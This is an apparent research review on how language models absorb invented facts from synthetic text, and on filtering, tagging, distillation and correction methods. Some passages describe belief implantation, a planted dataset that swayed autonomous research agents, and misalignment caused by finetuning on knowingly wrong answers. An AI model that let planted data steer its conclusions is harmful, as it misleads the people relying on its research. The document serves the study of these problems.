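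Human authors choose different numbers for their exercises, and a popular exercise spreads mostly as exact copies, which developers remove. Synthetic exercises can lack both protections. If one model writes 1,000 exercises about bakeries and uses 900 kWh in a fifth of them, it produces 200 differently worded texts with the same figure. That number reaches the upper end of the forgetting threshold, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could use facts from biographies when the wording varied in this way.

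A synthetic textbook can also leave out caveats that a model might include in a chat. If someone asked the model that wrote the exercise about bakery ovens, its answer might include the caveats that consumption varies a great deal and that 900 kWh is a guess. Textbooks aren't written that way, so the next model is trained on the figure without those caveats.

In experiments, synthetic text has both improved and harmed factual accuracy, depending on how it was made. Lee and colleagues found that a model learned more facts from machine-written retellings than from the originals. In an experiment by Sutradhar and Roger, models trained on invented documents that presented a false claim as fact became much more likely to accept other made-up things as real. Neither experiment included exercises, in which the figures are only hypothetical.

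### Model collapse

People often raise a different worry about synthetic data, called model collapse. If each generation of models trains on text written by the one before, the text becomes less varied, and rare words, facts and styles disappear.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the only texts about bakery ovens are 1,000 reports, each with one figure, and that a model learns exactly how often each figure occurs. The model then writes 1,000 new reports, and the next model trains only on those. A figure that occurs with frequency p is missing from n new reports with this probability:

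P(missing) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 of the 1,000 reports describe a large industrial bakery that uses 1,900 kWh a day, then p is 0.002 and the probability is about 0.135. Once the 1,900 is gone, no later model in the chain can bring it back. The overall variety can be measured by H, the chance that two randomly chosen reports give different figures. On average it shrinks by the same factor in each generation:

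H after t generations = H₀ (1 − 1/n)ᵗ

A set of 1,000 reports loses half its variety in about 700 generations, while a set of 10 does so in about 7. Collapse is therefore fastest on subjects with little text, where a model also absorbs invented figures most easily.

The two problems are otherwise different. In this simplified chain, chance alone decides which figures survive. A figure's share stays the same on average from one generation to the next, so an invented 900 that starts with 5% of the reports has a 5% chance of eventually displacing all the others, as does a true figure with the same share. Collapse does not add false figures. A collapsed model could give "about 800 kWh" for every bakery and be right on average, whereas a model that has absorbed the 900 from an exercise could be wrong without losing any variety.

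Real models depart from this picture in ways that can speed up collapse. They do not learn frequencies exactly, and developers often set them to favour their most likely outputs, so common figures become more common and rare ones rarer. Models also make new mistakes, which the next generation can learn. A chain of models may therefore lose variety and pick up falsehoods at the same time, but by separate mechanisms.

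Collapse also depends on discarding the old text. If developers keep the original 1,000 reports and add 1,000 new ones in each generation, the new reports make up half of the collection the first time, a third the second time and a quarter the third, so they shift the frequencies less and less. If one generation of full replacement adds 1 unit of random variation, these generations together add 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, which never exceeds 0.65.

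Keeping the old, human-written text in the collection would not solve the problem with the bakery exercise, because the figure of 900 is in that text.

### How little false text is enough?

The share of false text in the whole corpus is a poor guide to the danger. All the text about bixonimania would have been a vanishing fraction of any training set in 2024, but every word of it was invented. For a question about bakery ovens, what matters most is how the invented figures compare with the real ones on that subject. In a very simple model, the probability of an invented answer would be

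P(invented) = w·i / (w·i + r)

where i is the number of texts with the invented figure, r is the number with real figures, and w is the weight that a text marked as hypothetical carries relative to a plain report. If the model ignores the word "suppose", w is 1, and 90 exercises against 10 meter readings give a 90% chance of the invented figure. If the model discounts exercises by a factor of ten, w is 0.1 and the chance falls to 47%. With no meter readings at all, it is 100% whatever the discount. Real models are not counting machines, and nobody has measured w for exercises. The formula does explain why a label helps least where there is nothing to set against the labelled text.

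An exercise must still appear often enough in the training data, because a model forgets between appearances. If the estimate by Chang, Park and colleagues is right, a 100-token exercise has to make up at least one token in every 700 million to 3 billion for learning to accumulate. A model needs a much larger share to firmly learn a claim that other text contradicts.

The timing of synthetic text can matter more than its quantity. In the pretraining experiment by Tice, Radmard and colleagues, about half a billion tokens of invented stories about bad AI behaviour added at the end of training had a larger effect than roughly ten times as many spread throughout. This result concerns behaviour, but it suggests that synthetic exercises may be riskier near the end of training, where developers often put the text they consider best.

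The size of the web hardly matters for retrieval, because one page is enough if the search system picks it. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested this on AI agents that carry out research projects by themselves. The experimenters planted a single made-up dataset, documented only in a "readme" file with no fake publications to support it. The user's prompt didn't mention the dataset, but the agents retrieved it in most runs, and it often changed their conclusions. Data invented to refute a hypothesis worked about as well as data invented to exaggerate it. In some runs the agents ignored the existing dataset, and in others they even questioned whether its methods were valid.

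## Labelling and preparing the training data

A developer who wants to keep the bakery's 900 kWh out of a model's answers can remove the exercise from the training data, label it, or rewrite it so that the figure no longer reads like a measurement. In each case, a person, or more realistically a program, must first find the invented text.

### Removing invented text

A model can't absorb a figure from a page it never trains on, so filtering is the most dependable method wherever it is practical. But filtering also removes everything else on the page. For example, the bakery exercise also teaches a model how to work out an electricity bill, and novels contain kinds of language that encyclopedias mostly lack.

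Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, measured what novels contribute by training two copies of BERT, an early Google language model that guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The first copy trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the second on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On Wikipedia articles that neither had seen, the copy without novels guessed 65% of the hidden words correctly and the copy with novels 63%. On unseen novels, the scores were 54% and 66%.

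Leaving out fiction therefore made the model twelve points worse on fiction and two points better on Wikipedia, perhaps partly because the first copy had read more Wikipedia. But even on Wikipedia, the copy trained on novels was better at a couple of dozen words, including pronouns such as "you" and "she", words from dialogue such as "say", and the verbs "could" and "would".

English often uses "would" and "could" to mark a supposition. A developer who removed all fiction to protect a model from invented facts might therefore make the model slightly worse at following hypotheticals. This is speculative, because BERT is small and old, and the training data for a model trained on trillions of words would include many uses of "would" outside fiction. Roland and So did not test whether either copy treated anything in the novels as fact.

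### Detecting fiction automatically

Programs can recognise fiction fairly reliably when given enough text. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024), Piper and Zhou counted how often each text used words from 40 broad categories, such as body parts and verbs of perception, and trained a classifier on the counts. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are fiction with the share of all fiction that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

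| Fiction | Nonfiction used for comparison | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | Contemporary books | 0.996 |
| Folk tales | Nineteenth-century books | 0.991 |
| Contemporary books | Contemporary books | 0.973 |
| English-language fiction from South Africa, Nigeria and India | Contemporary books | 0.893 |
| Pages from a large historical library | Pages from the same library | 0.886 |

The score for fiction from South Africa, Nigeria and India is lower mainly because there were only 243 books to learn from. A similarly small set of other contemporary fiction scored 0.901.

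For shorter passages, Piper and Zhou finetuned BERT, which scored 0.80 on single sentences and 0.90 on five sentences at a time. Half of the test passages were fiction, which makes the task easier than filtering a real corpus. If only 100 of 10,000 sentences were fiction, the classifier, at its single-sentence error rates, would correctly flag 81 of them and wrongly flag about 2,260 others.

A classifier of this kind would probably miss the bakery exercise. The best clues to fiction were characters who see, move and touch things, and the exercise has no characters. The classifier also gives one label to a whole passage, so it cannot mark a supposition inside a factual document.

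A classifier trained on contemporary books recognised 67.5% of GPT-4's ordinary short stories as fiction, but none of the stories that Piper and Zhou had asked GPT-4 to fill with historical dates and social groups, without describing anyone's body. Training the classifier on folk tales instead raised both figures to nearly 100%. A model could most easily mistake invented text for fact when it resembles history or a report, and a detector may miss such text unless its own training data included something similar.

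A capable language model could probably do better by reading each page and labelling every sentence, since such models follow "suppose" well in context, but this would take a lot of computation. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 8 billion weights to give each document a topic of two or three words. This took about 1,500 hours of processor time, about as much as pretraining the researchers' own model, which had 1.6 billion weights. Labelling would take a smaller share of the computation when training a much larger model.

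### Keeping what the model already believes

Filters can also work on individual claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares ways of choosing finetuning data to make a model's long answers more accurate. The experiments used either text known to be true, from Wikipedia, or text the model had written itself, with ten versions for each person, plot or medical term.

The researchers split the text into single claims, removed the doubtful ones and had another model rejoin the rest. One filter kept only the claims that the Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe on the model's activations to keep only those the model seemed to represent as true. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct when Mistral 7B, a small chat model, later gave answers about subjects outside the finetuning data.

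| Finetuning data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9 | 34.4 | 56.8 |
| Wikipedia claims that the probe accepted | 66.9 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| The model's own claims that Wikipedia supported | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| The model's own claims that the probe accepted | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

The last method also did best with two other models, though in one case only by a tenth of a point. Finetuning one of them, Llama 2, on Wikipedia text reduced its share of correct claims about plots from 47.4% to 25.8%. Earlier work suggests that training a model on true statements that are unfamiliar to it can encourage it to state things it doesn't know, which may explain the drop. The gains came with a loss of detail. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to 10 or 11, and it declined to answer 29% of the time.

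This method should reduce fabrication, but it offers little protection against figures that a model has already absorbed. If the model learned the 900 kWh figure as a fact during pretraining, the probe may well accept it, as the standard probes of Slocum and colleagues classified most implanted claims as true. The filter could also reject a real meter reading because the model had never encountered it.

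The plots also show that the labels "true" and "false" are not enough. A claim that the detective dies in the last chapter counts as correct if Wikipedia's summary supports it, although the detective is fictional.

### Labelling documents by source

A developer can keep invented text in the training data and tag each document with its source. Gao and colleagues put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. They give the example of web pages about Tim Cook, long the head of Apple, which range from biographies to a meme with the line "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Ordinary pretraining treats all these pages alike.

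The model could use the tag to predict the document, but it was not trained to predict the tag itself. For the last 10% of training, the researchers removed the tags so that the model would also work without them. The resulting model needed 160 billion tokens to match the average score that an ordinary model reached on ten standard tests after 240 billion. The untagged stage was necessary because a model trained only on tagged text scored well below the ordinary one when the tags were missing.

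The tags also affected answers. On a test of common sense, the model got 53.6% right when the questions followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% when they followed the address of a trivia site. It had evidently learned that different sites contain different kinds of writing. However, this doesn't show whether the model keeps a joke from a tagged forum out of its answer to an untagged question, which is what matters for invented facts.

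Replacing every address with a random string worked just as well on the standard tests. The benefit apparently came from marking which documents belong together, so a tag for fiction might not need to contain the word "fiction".

Allen-Zhu and Li found a larger effect in a 2024 experiment on how much knowledge a model can store. One eighth of the training text was useful biographies, which gave each fact 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies of people drawn from a separate pool of 100 million, hardly any of whom appeared twice. The junk reduced how much the model stored from the useful biographies by a factor of 20. Putting the same special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss to a factor of 2, although nothing in the training text explained the token.

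This is encouraging for efforts to improve what a model learns from good sources, but both sets of people were invented. The token separated facts by whether they recur, so a textbook exercise that hundreds of websites reproduce could count as useful knowledge.

The choice of label matters. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on educational web pages. A model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion when each page was preceded by its full web address or a finely graded quality score. A quality score with only three levels made no noticeable difference, nor did a label combining 24 broad topics with 24 formats. A simple label such as "fact", "fiction" or "exercise" would be at least as coarse, but it might still help a model tell these kinds of text apart, since the study measured general knowledge and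 speed of learning rather than this ability.

Tags are already in use outside small experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes a released model, reports putting a readable line in front of each training document with its content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. These example types don't separate fact from invention, because "book" covers both novels and physics textbooks, and a textbook itself mixes laws of nature with invented figures in worked examples.

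These studies measured knowledge, learning speed or the tone of the model's writing, and none tested whether tags help a model separate facts from illustrations. The most relevant evidence is still the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which models learned somewhat less from definitions whose tag had proved unreliable.

Tags can also make a model worse at inferring the kind of text it is given. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Five choices, each between two sets of grammar rules, gave 32 possible grammars. Half of the training sentences had tags showing some or all of these choices. The models then had to continue untagged sentences.

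A model trained without tags finished a sentence grammatically 81% of the time when given its first five symbols. A model trained with tags for three of the choices did so 7% of the time, and one trained with tags for all five never did. When given 25 symbols, all three models scored between 82% and 88%. Higuchi and colleagues conclude that the tagged models had become worse at inferring the grammar from little evidence. If real language works the same way, a model trained with "hypothetical" tags could become worse at noticing an untagged hypothetical in a short prompt, which models currently do well.

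### A prefix that hides a claim

Slocum and colleagues also used a kind of tag, a short prefix on their synthetic documents. It affected how often a model mentioned the implanted claim much more than whether the model believed it. So many training documents were about the claim that a model could lower its loss by assigning the subject a higher probability in every context. With the prefix, it could learn to raise that probability only after the prefix.

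Combining the prefix with ordinary web pages also almost removed the model's ability to name the claim when told that it had recently learned something false. A similar tag on textbook exercises could therefore make the 900 kWh figure harder for developers to notice, because it would come up less often, although a direct question about bakery ovens could still bring it out.

Small changes to the prefix affected belief. The loss normally excluded the prefix, and when the researchers included it, belief fell somewhat, particularly on questions about the claim's consequences. They also tried excluding longer openings from the loss, such as a summary of the document or its first third, and some of these weakened belief too. The researchers counted this as a drawback because they wanted the model to believe the claims. Someone who wants to prevent belief has reason to test which parts of a labelled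 document the loss should cover.

More natural signs of reliability had little effect. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, plausible invented ones or none, and the models absorbed the claims as fact equally in each case. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced this effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

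### Marking every sentence

A label at the top of a document may be too far from the fact it describes. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried to teach a small model to cite the training document behind each of its answers. They made 100,000 documents from facts about invented people and gave each one an identifier built from surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained the model on all the documents, then trained it to answer and cite using half of them, and tested it on the other half.

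The model was poor at citing the right source when the identifier appeared only at the beginning or end of a document. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice of source was right for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. Khalifa and colleagues think a single identifier becomes linked to the document as a whole instead of to each fact in it. A single identifier at the end could also work if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

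Repeating the identifier added about 80% to the number of training tokens and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn where an individual fact came from if the label is close enough to the fact and later training teaches the model to use the label.

The bakery exercise could carry its status in the same way, in ordinary words.

| Original | Rewritten |
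|---|---|
| Suppose a bakery's ovens use 900 kWh a day. | An imaginary bakery has ovens that use 900 kWh a day, a number made up for this exercise. |
| Electricity costs $0.20 per kWh. | The exercise sets the price of electricity at $0.20 per kWh, which is also a made-up number. |
| How much does the bakery pay to run its ovens for 30 days? | With these made-up numbers, how much would the imaginary bakery pay to run its ovens for 30 days? |
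| Answer: $5,400. | Answer: with these made-up numbers, it would pay 900 × $0.20 × 30 = $5,400. |

The biggest change is to the second sentence, which now keeps its status even when it stands alone. The last line is a conditional, which is all the exercise supports.

It is less certain what a model would learn from the new version. Training would still make "900" more likely after words about a bakery's ovens, and disclaimers have failed in a very similar situation. The label now comes after the number, though, which might help. A language model writes from left to right, so it learns to add a label after a number only if the training text puts it there. A model that later wrote "900 kWh a day" in an answer to a user might then continue with "a number made up for this exercise".

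There is some indirect support for putting labels last. Khalifa and colleagues placed their repeated identifiers after each fact. Fan and colleagues found that their three-level quality score had no effect at the start of a page, but sped up learning when they moved it to the end and trained the model to predict it. That model needed 80 billion tokens to match the performance of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion.

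The rewritten exercise still lacks a real figure for how much electricity bakery ovens use. A developer who has a measured figure could add it, giving the model a better one to answer with. Otherwise, the developer could add that consumption varies and that the exercise is no guide to it. A program could also change the figures in each copy of an exercise and recompute the answer, so that no single number recurs. But the model might then absorb the range of the invented figures, and a randomly chosen range would be no more reliable than the 900.

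Rewriting carries a risk, because varied wording makes a fact easier for a model to use. If a developer produces ten careful versions of the exercise and keeps the original, the model may learn the figure of 900 better than before. The developer should replace the original with one rewritten version and include the labels in every copy of it.

None of these studies trained a model on exercises with a status label in every sentence and then asked it an ordinary question about the subject, though others may have done so. Khalifa and colleagues came closest, but their model had to give a source when asked. A model that has learned to cite the source of the 900 figure could still use it without comment in an energy budget for a new shop.

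## Changing the training procedure and correcting afterwards

Labelling and rewriting both change the text a model trains on. A developer can instead leave the text alone and change how it updates the model, or train in the usual way and repair the model later.

### Editing the gradient

Disclaimers had little effect in Penman's baseline runs. In July 2026, Penman proposed a remedy called Goggles, a set of small neural networks, one for each part of the model that has a LoRA correction. While the LoRA trains on an invented document that carries no disclaimer, the Goggles alter the gradient that updates the LoRA, so that the model learns the content as fictional.

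For each token, a Goggles network receives three inputs:

- the activations entering that part of the model, which depend on the document's text
- the gradient at the LoRA's output, which indicates how ordinary training would change that output
- the LoRA's current output, which reflects what it has learned so far

From these the network computes an edit, r̂, averaged over the document's tokens. Training adds the edit to the ordinary gradient g before each update:

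φ_new = Adam(φ_old, g + r̂)

Here φ stands for the LoRA's weights, and Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into updates. For the bakery exercise, a good r̂ would cancel the part of the update that makes the model more likely to answer "900" to an ordinary question. It would also make the model more likely to add that the figure is made up. After finetuning, the developer removes the Goggles and keeps an ordinary LoRA.

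### Teaching the Goggles what to edit

Nobody knows in advance which r̂ has this effect, so Penman trains the Goggles to find it. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 wrote about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, with roughly ten questions for each subject. Some documents made false claims about real things, and others described things that do not exist. Penman added four larger existing collections, each about a single invention.

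The training needs a "teacher" model whose prompt identifies the documents as fictional. Penman used Qwen3-8B, the model the Goggles are meant for, and gave it a prompt containing the claim, the document's status, any corresponding real fact and an instruction to answer as though from memory. When asked about an invented material, the teacher answered that "Crysolene-7 is a fictional two-dimensional polymer that does not exist in reality". The "student" is Qwen3-8B with a LoRA trained on the documents through the Goggles, and it receives only the question.

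Training runs in two nested loops.

1. The inner loop trains a LoRA on invented documents by ordinary next-token prediction, with the Goggles editing the gradients.
2. The outer loop compares the student's answers with the teacher's and adjusts the Goggles, so that LoRAs trained through them later will match the teacher more closely.

The outer loop minimises this loss:

L(ψ) = Σₛ [KL_claim(φₛ) + λ · KL_locality(φₛ)]

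ψ stands for the Goggles' weights, and φₛ for the LoRA at one of several checkpoints in the inner loop. The claim term uses questions about the invented content. The locality term uses unrelated questions, which the student should answer as the original model does. Without it, the Goggles could lower the loss by making the model call everything fictional. Penman gave both terms equal weight (λ = 1).

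Both terms are averages of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token x differ from the teacher's:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σₓ p_student(x) · log[p_student(x) / p_teacher(x)]

The divergence is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns "900" a probability of 0.01 and the student assigns it 0.6. If all other tokens count as one group, the divergence is about 2.1. It falls to 0.14 when the student's probability drops to 0.1.

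Tracing the Goggles' effect through hundreds of LoRA updates would take too much memory, so Penman replays only two stretches of three updates from every 20 and calculates the Goggles' gradients from those. The inner runs start short and grow to at most 300 updates. Training broke down when Penman let them grow much longer or lengthened them too quickly.

Training one set of Goggles took about 12 hours on 16 H100 processors, or 190 GPU-hours. A developer needs to train a set only once for each combination of model, LoRA configuration and status, such as "fictional", and can then use it on new documents without a teacher.

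### Results and limits of the Goggles

Penman tested the finished Goggles on the four sets from the disclaimer runs, none of which had been used to train them. The table shows the share of answers that treated the invented content as false.

| Test set | Disclaimers | Goggles, "fictional" | Goggles, named source | In-context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
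| Dentist | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Novelists | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.93 | Not run |
| Mixed | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.98 | Not run |

An appendix gives 0.90 on the Sheeran set for both the "fictional" Goggles and in-context distillation, so small differences in that row mean little.

For the "named source" version, the teacher attributed each document to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The finetuned models evidently learned this as a fact about the content, since they named Redwood almost every time they were asked whether the content was real, and never in answer to neutral questions. This resembles what a person remembers about a textbook exercise more closely than a bare tendency to deny the claim would.

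The Goggles did little measurable damage. After training on the Sheeran documents, the model scored 0.70 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same as before. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 0.46, up from 0.43, a difference within the margin of error. Answers about real things related to the inventions also changed very little, but Qwen probably knew those things already. A model that called every unfamiliar name fictional would do well on the Novelists set, and these checks don't show how the model would treat a real but obscure novelist.

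Penman also tested which parts of the design matter by removing or changing them. Training broke down when the networks received an average over the document instead of individual tokens, and also when they had no access to the LoRA's current output. Goggles trained only on inner runs of 20 updates worked moderately well in short tests but ruined the model in long ones, where its GPQA score fell to 0.04. Restricting each network's edits to a single direction reduced resistance on the Novelists set to 0.26. Reversing the KL divergence made little difference.

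The Goggles also gave the LoRAs an unusual structure. About 99% of their strength was in one direction, where they were on average about twelve times as strong as an ordinary LoRA. Limiting this growth did not reduce resistance. The Goggles may be storing a general signal for "fictional" alongside the individual facts, but nobody has tested this.

The evidence comes from one author, one model with 8 billion weights, and one training method, LoRA. The margins of error come from reshuffling the documents for a single trained set of Goggles, so they don't include variation between sets. Penman reports that the Goggles have no effect if the LoRA trains at a lower learning rate than the one used to train the Goggles. Yet the long runs succeeded at a tenth of that rate, perhaps because they had 656 steps instead of 20. Those runs also kept the Goggles on for every invented document, so they don't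 show what would happen if later training repeated the claim without the Goggles.

Treating the bakery exercise as fictional would also be wrong, because its arithmetic is correct. A developer would need a teacher that treats the 900 kWh figure as made up and the calculation as sound. Goggles might be able to learn this distinction from such a teacher, but both of Penman's versions treated the planted content as entirely made up.

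### In-context distillation

Learning from a better-informed teacher is an older idea than the Goggles. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) recounts that early work on context distillation trained models to behave as if a fixed text, such as a persona or a set of principles, were always in the prompt. The same technique can teach a model the content of a document. In the standard form that *RoDeL* (2026) describes, a teacher with the document in its prompt answers questions about it, and a student is trained to give the same answers without the document.

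Penman combined in-context distillation with ordinary finetuning. The student trained on the invented documents and, in the same run, learned to match a teacher whose context labelled them as fictional. The results were similar whether the weight of the teacher's part of the loss was half, equal to or double that of the finetuning part. As the table shows, the combination did about as well as the Goggles on the Sheeran set and better on the Dentist set.

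Distillation needs separate questions and teacher's answers for every subject. Penman did not run it on the 74 subjects in the Novelists and Mixed sets, which would have required about 1,000 questions. At that rate, a million textbook exercises would need some 14 million questions. But for a developer with a dozen known falsehoods, distillation is the simpler choice and avoids the 190 GPU-hours.

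Unlike disclaimers, both methods directly target the model's answers to later questions. Distillation trains the model on such questions and the right way to answer them. The Goggles learn how to alter the updates from new documents by training on many such questions.

Training across thousands of subjects may also do less unintended damage than training on one. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to believe claims in a marked part of its prompt, and it kept most of its ability to tell real things from made-up ones, unlike their models finetuned on a single false claim. However, its training data also included ordinary requests and some true claims.

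### Training on labelled falsehoods

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose finetuning a model on text in which 5 to 10% consists of false claims, each paired with a correction, and the rest is truthful. They call this immunisation. They collected 1,847 claims that fact-checkers had rejected, including political falsehoods and myths about COVID-19, and drew on the fact-checkers' explanations for the corrections.

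The conference version, *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2026), reports tests on four chat models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. With 5% labelled falsehoods, the models rejected an average of 76% of false claims, up from 46%, and their TruthfulQA score rose from 40% to 53%. Adding more labelled falsehoods helped less and less. At 20%, Mistral 7B rejected 85% of false claims, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 58.4% to 55.2%.

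Some of the effect carried over to other subjects. A model immunised only with health claims rejected 84% of false health claims, 69% of false science claims and 62% of false political ones. Raza and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the style of misinformation, such as vague appeals to "some experts". Learning that style would help little with the bakery exercise, which is written in the same sober style as true statements.

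The scores compare immunised models with the same models before any finetuning, so training on the corrections alone might have achieved as much. A high rejection rate could also mean either that a model recognises falsehoods or that it has become more likely to say no in general. Raza and colleagues warn that immunised models might refuse legitimate questions.

The immunisation tests measure whether a model rejects a false claim put to it, but the problem with hypothetical figures is what the model learns from later documents. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on explanations of how researchers implant claims, and this gave it no protection against later documents. A limited search found no independent test of immunisation and no test of whether it makes a model less likely to absorb new invented claims.

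Immunisation does have one clear advantage over disclaimers, since each correction can supply the facts about its own claim.

### More clean text, or the true facts?

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether continuing to train a model on good text removes a falsehood it has already absorbed, and compared this with training on the matching true statements. They first finetuned models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", usually 1,000 for each of 11 countries. They finetuned control models on the same number of sentences with the true capitals.

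Further clean training did not remove the false answers. In one study, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights received another 2,048 updates, about 2 million tokens, on geography text that left out the 11 countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In a smaller study that used fresh background text, the Llama model still asserted 11 of its 12 false capitals afterwards, and the Gemma model asserted all 12.

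True statements about the same countries worked much better. After correction, the Qwen model preferred the true capital in 163 of 165 comparisons, compared with 14 after the same amount of clean training. The corrected Llama and Gemma models named all 12 capitals correctly. They did not return to the false ones during another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

This may be consistent with the forgetting that Chang, Park and colleagues measured. False statements made up about 35% of the text in the main Qwen runs, far more than a stray exercise would, and 2 million tokens is very little further training. Still, text about bakery ovens is likely to correct a figure for bakery ovens much more effectively than good text in general.

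### Correct answers, wrong decisions

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether the models would use what they said. They designed a game with eight cards, each naming a city. A fixed rule picks the card for the capital of a given country, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is one of four listed cities. The correct answers for any two cities differ on four questions, so the rule still picks the right card if one answer is wrong.

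Eight models trained on the false capitals preferred them in 96 to 100% of direct comparisons, but the game ended on the false capital in only 3 to 21% of cases, 2 to 14 percentage points more often than after truthful training. These rates are low partly because the false capital wins only if several answers agree on it. But even on single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model's answers fit the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for the controls. A model can therefore state a falsehood reliably but seldom apply it, and such a model would not count as believing the claim in the sense used here.

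The smallest model sometimes switched from the true to the false capital in a game even though it still preferred the true one when asked directly. With 500 false statements for each country, this happened in 26 of the 63 games in which it switched.

Tian and Rizoiu replaced every true statement about the 11 countries with a false one, then corrected the models with true statements. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but the game ended on the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than chance. Before the correction, the same models had scored 81 to 94%. Control models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88% after the same correction.

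The false capitals won only 25 of 825 games, so they had not come back. Instead, the yes-or-no answers had become almost random. The models answered "true" to 50% of the questions where that was correct and to 49% of the others. The correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to use the facts in yes-or-no questions, but it is unclear why.

The damage was much smaller when the original training had kept the true statements and added false ones beside them. In that study, correction lowered the game score only from 89% to 83%. But some trace of the falsehoods remained. When told to use the false capital, corrected models did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for corrected controls.

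The evidence for near-total failure in the game comes from one small model and three runs. Corrected Llama and Gemma models also did badly on decisions, but their controls did too, so the earlier training on false statements may not be the cause. The game result is weak evidence that corrections generally do this much harm, but it is a good reason to test corrected models on tasks as well as questions.

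### When the number fades and the story stays

Another experiment by Tian and Rizoiu is closer to the problem of made-up figures. In January 2020, police in New South Wales, Australia, reported that 183 people had faced legal action over that season's bushfires, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as 183 arrests for arson. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 short passages from such posts, which made up 1.8% of the total.

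They asked the model how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, and checked whether its answer was above 50 and above 100. About a quarter of the way through training, it gave 183 in 22 of 48 answers. By the end, it gave 183 in only 3, mostly because it had switched to 133. But wrong results on the two thresholds rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text also often gave 133 and were wrong 68 times, so the posts caused only part of the error.

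If figures from exercises behave similarly, a developer who checks for "900 kWh" could miss an absorbed figure that has changed to 950. Asking the model for a range, or for a decision that depends on the figure, would be a better check.

The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct 24 but described "arrests for arson" led the models to assert such arrests in 58% of answers. After training on passages with 183 and the correct wording about charges, the models never asserted arson arrests but repeated the 183 in 42% of answers. A correction may therefore have to address the number and what it supposedly measures separately. Correcting the models with evidence in the prompt was easier. When the prompt explained the difference between the legal categories, none of 12 answers from models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests.

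### Training a model against its beliefs

Corrections may carry another risk when a model has firmly absorbed the falsehood as fact. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then tested it for misalignment with unrelated questions. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% with mildly wrong answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones. The finetuned models gave wrong answers like those in their training data, but still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

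They also implanted one false outcome for each of 12 recent events, using two sets of training data. One set came from a model told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the outcome was true. The story-based data produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. With the plain assertions, misalignment was higher when a probe indicated more strongly that the model still believed the truth. The correlation was 0.96, excluding one exceptional event. A content filter flagged hardly any of the data in either set.

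If a model has absorbed a falsehood, a true correction also contradicts what it believes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues make this point about updates in general, but they did not test corrections of implanted falsehoods. If the effect carries over, a correction should explain the true facts and their consequences well enough for the model to believe them, because a long series of bare statements would be riskier. The risk should be small for the bakery's 900 kWh figure, because a model is unlikely to hold a strong belief about it.

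### Unlearning a claim

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested it on claims from scientific papers in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, and gave bixonimania as an example of why it is needed. They took papers from Dolma, part of the training data of the OLMo models, including 91 that journals had since retracted. They used GPT-5 to extract the claims and write several questions about each.

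The researchers divided the questions about each claim into two sets, used one for unlearning and tested the model on both. If unlearning removes the claim, performance should fall on both sets. The general objective is to minimise

E_forget[log p(a | q)] − λ · E_retain[log p(a | q)]

where E is an average over pairs of a question q and its answer a. The first part makes the old answers less likely. The second protects answers that the model should keep, and λ sets the balance between them.

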